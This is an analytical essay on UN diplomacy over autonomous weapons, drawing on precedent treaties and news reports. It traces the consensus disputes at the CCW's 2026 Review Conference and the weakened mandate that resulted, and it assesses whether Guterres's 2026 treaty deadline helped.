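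These votes are weaker evidence for a treaty than they look, because the 2024 and 2025 resolutions did not open negotiations. The 2024 resolution created informal consultations, which 96 states attended in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* praised the meeting for being open to every UN member and for covering subjects the CCW had neglected, such as human rights law. But the 2025 resolution did not provide for a second round of consultations. It asked CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation," which left the matter with the forum campaigners were criticising.

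The Assembly can go further when enough states want it to. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, and it did so in 2017 with one vote against and one abstention. Under consensus, that one vote against would have blocked the treaty. Because the nuclear-armed states stayed away, the conference was able to agree on a clear prohibition, but the treaty did not include any government that had the weapons.

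### The landmine and cluster munition precedents

States can also negotiate outside the UN. Human Rights Watch recommends two precedents, both of which began after a CCW review conference disappointed the states that wanted a ban.

The CCW's First Review Conference, in 1995 and 1996, restricted landmines further but did not ban them. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Only states that had committed to that goal could take full part in the final negotiations, and the rest could observe. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote on substance, but no vote was needed. States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997, and 121 signed it that December.

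During the talks, campaigners helped defeat US proposals for a geographic exception and for reservations. The United States could not weaken the treaty because it had no veto, but it did not join the treaty.

Norway did something similar for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It announced a separate process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, after several states had refused to negotiate a protocol. Forty-six states endorsed the goal of a ban in February 2007, and 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

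China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both the landmine treaty and the cluster munition convention. Human Rights Watch argues that the treaties worked anyway. By 2022, members of the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and members of the cluster munition convention had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stockpiles. Human Rights Watch adds that many countries outside the convention were phasing out cluster munitions. The stockpile figures show that members kept their promises. The phasing-out is better evidence that the convention influenced non-members, although states also retire weapons for unrelated reasons.

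Autonomous weapons might not follow the same course. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but an army may be able to make an existing drone autonomous by changing its software. Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban over Russian threats.

### Nakamitsu's defence of the CCW

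Nakamitsu defended the CCW in her September 2026 message to the preparatory committee, calling it "a uniquely important instrument". She said its strength "has always rested on the willingness of states to engage constructively, bridge differences" and look for solutions. She also repeated the joint appeal's description of the Review Conference as the "clearest path available" to a decision on negotiations, and urged states to "seize this opportunity".

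She did not mention the General Assembly route in that message, or say what states should do if one party blocked a mandate. These omissions do not show that she opposed other venues, since "clearest" does not mean "only," and a meeting called to prepare a CCW conference was an unlikely place to recommend leaving the CCW. Her office, UNODA, notes in its description of the convention that any party may propose a protocol under Article 8, though it does not advise anyone to do so.

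By then, her critics were asking for the same next step. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged CCW parties to adopt a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference, four years after the organisation had told states to look outside the CCW. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials made a similar call that month at a New York event that six governments co-sponsored. Stop Killer Robots wrote that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself." The practical difference was that the campaigners had a plan in case of a veto and Nakamitsu had not announced one.

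Some evidence supports her defence. CCW parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and in September 2026 none of them blocked the GGE's report. Rosert, who wants to end the consensus practice, accepts that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all agreed to, and that opponents may gradually change their positions if they keep hearing the other side's arguments. A separate treaty would lose some of that exchange between the two sides.

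But if the CCW's strength depends on states' willingness to compromise, it can achieve little when one of them is unwilling. The parties reached consensus in September, but they kept Russia and the United States in agreement partly by removing provisions that many others wanted.

Keeping the two governments in the negotiations would not necessarily bind them either. Russia, for example, could let the others adopt a protocol and then decline to join it. A treaty among willing states would have the same limitation, but Russia could not weaken it first. Such a treaty could also include the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners want and the GGE's text lacks.

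The best argument for trying the CCW first is therefore that treaty supporters lose little by it, provided they limit how long they will wait. Stop Killer Robots wanted any negotiating mandate to last one year. Nakamitsu asked for "a sense of urgency" but did not propose a limit. If states later moved the talks elsewhere, UN officials could still help them. During the cluster munition talks, the UN's mine action service provided technical expertise, and its development programme helped run a sponsorship scheme for countries with limited resources.

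## Whether a 2026 treaty was realistic

Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November that year, ended without an agreement even to negotiate one. Robert in den Bosch had said in March, as chair of the GGE, that states would realistically not meet the 2026 deadline.

### Doubts before the deadline

The schedule alone supported In den Bosch's view. His group's mandate ended with a report to the Review Conference, which was due to close on 20 November. The parties would then have had less than six weeks left in 2026 to turn that report into a treaty and adopt it.

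Participants in a Japan Institute of International Affairs discussion in May 2025 saw the obstacles as political, above all a lack of trust. If they were right, more drafting time would help very little, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to limit its own weapons, however well drafted the treaty is.

Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that the choice between a treaty and no treaty is a false one. On that view, missing the 2026 deadline matters less, because governments can also restrain autonomous weapons through guidelines or national policy, although they can ignore these more easily than a treaty.

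The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, by contrast, argued that the time was right for a treaty. There was much to support this, as states had a draft text, a growing number wanted to negotiate, and autonomous weapons were not yet widely used. Rules are generally easier to agree before armies depend on a weapon. That is a reason to start promptly, but it does not show that states could finish by December 2026.

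The date alone did not rule out a treaty. Guterres announced it in July 2023, almost three and a half years ahead, whereas Canada needed only 14 months from its invitation to the signing of the landmine ban. But the CCW, unlike Canada, could not go ahead without Russia and the United States.

Pessimism about the CCW could also go too far. On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported doubts that the GGE would reach agreement. The group adopted a weakened final report the same day.

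### The mandates on offer

By October 2026, even the governments pressing hardest for a treaty had stopped aiming for one that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They wanted a draft protocol in time for the 2027 annual meeting.

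On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version, a mandate with 15 negotiating days a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States made a very different proposal on 4 November. It wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. The US paper argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which compares the proposals with the mandate that the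 parties eventually adopted:

| Mandate | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

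Some European governments took a middle position. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Both had earlier joined the group that was ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, but that group's statement referred to negotiating "an instrument," which left room for governments that did not want a protocol.

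Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. The diplomats were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a public statement, but it fits Japan's published 2024 position, which called for effective rules instead of legally binding provisions.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution urging CCW parties to move to negotiations. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, but this support did not help the CCW talks in Geneva. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained.

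### Five days without an agenda

Russia objected to the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that day. The dispute was over the rights of observers, mainly whether and when the European Union, which is an observer, could speak. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak.

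The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They met informally all week instead, which got around Russia's objection but kept observers out. Meeting informally also prevented them from formally examining how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference. They also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration. Their final document records these failures without naming the states responsible.

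Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, did not blame Russia alone. He told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that many delegations increasingly see the EU as a "disruptive actor" because it speaks out strongly on Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza. That may explain why some governments had limited sympathy for the EU, but not why a dispute about speaking rights had to hold up the whole agenda.

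### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, according to Løvold, whose account of the closed talks is the most detailed available. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its main provisions in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate," and others wanted to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments."

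On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol." Nobody seemed sure what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. Overnight, as the treaty's supporters made concessions, the proposal became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol," and then the same instrument without that presumption.

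At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30, negotiators had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

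Negotiating a text means bargaining over commitments that governments expect to accept at the end. A delegation can elaborate a text, or work it out in detail, without accepting that a binding agreement should follow. The difference had practical importance for Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The verb in a mandate does not settle the outcome, however. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted five years later. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, but the GGE's new mandate leaves that open, referring only to an instrument "without prejudging its nature."

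A vaguely worded mandate can still lead to a binding text. In December 2002, CCW parties told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after a war, and in November 2003 they adopted it as Protocol V. In 2021 they told the GGE to "elaborate" possible measures on autonomous weapons, but no instrument followed because the parties would not agree to one.

The events of the last night also support the diagnosis in the Japanese discussion. In September the same governments had agreed on how to characterise the weapons and on a set of elements, but in November they could not agree to "negotiate" on that basis. Better drafting would not have solved this, since Russia was refusing to negotiate.

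### What the parties agreed

The GGE now has two years to write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will build on the elements in its September report, which the conference endorsed. It must also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further, and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

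The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the annual meeting of CCW parties on 10–12 November, and the full report is due at the annual meeting in 2028. The conference also approved one more full-time post in the unit that supports the convention.

The GGE's mandate has expanded since 2023, from producing the elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. But a single party can still block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

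Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is largely true of the veto, but the United States had asked for five years and a document that was non-binding from the outset. It got two years, with the question of whether the document would be binding left open. The number of meeting days matches the US proposal, and the 2028 date matches Schialer's.

### Reactions and Nakamitsu's reply

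Campaigners sharply criticized the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate," and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The outcome also fell short of the negotiating mandate Human Rights Watch had requested in September. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the outcome an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere."

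The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate," but saw a strong signal in the number of states that had supported negotiations. Rauf called the result a missed opportunity after more than a decade of work. Rauf thought a separate process, like the one that produced the cluster munition ban, would depend on whether the next two years of CCW work produced anything meaningful and, if not, whether treaty supporters were willing to leave.

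Governments were more positive. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference, so the ministry had some reason to present it as a success. Negotiators claimed less, telling NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function.

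Nakamitsu's reply was closer to the governments' view. At the closing briefing she said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open." *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that she called the outcome a "significant achievement." She acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, given Guterres's hopes for a binding deal that year.

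She was right about the mandate, which requires the GGE to consider a protocol. A diplomat who attended the talks similarly said in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate." But the critics doubted that Russia and the United States would ever let the CCW adopt one, and in her reported remarks Nakamitsu does not explain what would change either government's position.

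Nakamitsu asked for more than the parties had just agreed. They had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate to satisfy Russia. A few hours later, she urged countries to start work as early as Monday on an "as strong as possible instrument to prohibit and regulate" the weapons. She did not criticise the removal in the remarks that the Associated Press reported.

### Whether the deadline helped

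Supporters of the deadline can argue that it focused effort and drew in more states, and the timing is some evidence for this. CCW parties agreed the GGE's mandate a month after the joint call of October 2023, and support for negotiations grew quickly as the deadline approached.

The GGE would probably have faced a 2026 deadline even if Guterres had not set one, because a review conference was due that year. Most of the recorded growth in support came in the year before the conference, when governments had to decide what to ask for. Because the two deadlines coincided, the figures cannot show how much each contributed to that growth.

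The states' own explanation also suggests that something other than the deadline made them ready to negotiate. In a joint statement quoted by Automated Decision Research, the 42 states for which Brazil spoke in 2025 cited the rolling text. War may have influenced governments too. In Sudan drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR, although people still controlled those drones remotely.

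The deadline may still have helped indirectly by giving campaigners and sympathetic ministers a date to quote. Showing that it changed a government's position would require evidence from inside that government, such as a cabinet paper or an official's account of the decision. The 2021 review conference had no such UN deadline and produced a weaker mandate, but the comparison is suggestive at best because by 2026 the parties also had an agreed set of elements and several more years of war to consider.

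The deadline did not win the support of the states whose consent mattered most. Russia opposed the General Assembly's resolutions throughout, and the United States began voting against them in 2025, though there is no evidence that the deadline caused the US shift.

The opposite claim, that missing the deadline damaged the UN's credibility, is also hard to prove. Most critics in November were angry at the consensus rule, Russia and the United States, or the CCW. Pakistan had told the conference that its decision on autonomous weapons "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention." Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome called into question whether the negotiating framework was viable. These critics were concerned about the failure to start negotiations, which would have been just as disappointing if Guterres had never named a year.

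The 2026 deadline made the result look worse. A mandate to write an instrument by 2028 would otherwise have been a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, but it was a failure measured against the goal of a treaty by 2026. Nakamitsu had to present it to the press while acknowledging what Guterres had hoped for. The Associated Press described his deadline as one for launching negotiations, which is less than he had asked for in 2023, and states missed that goal too.
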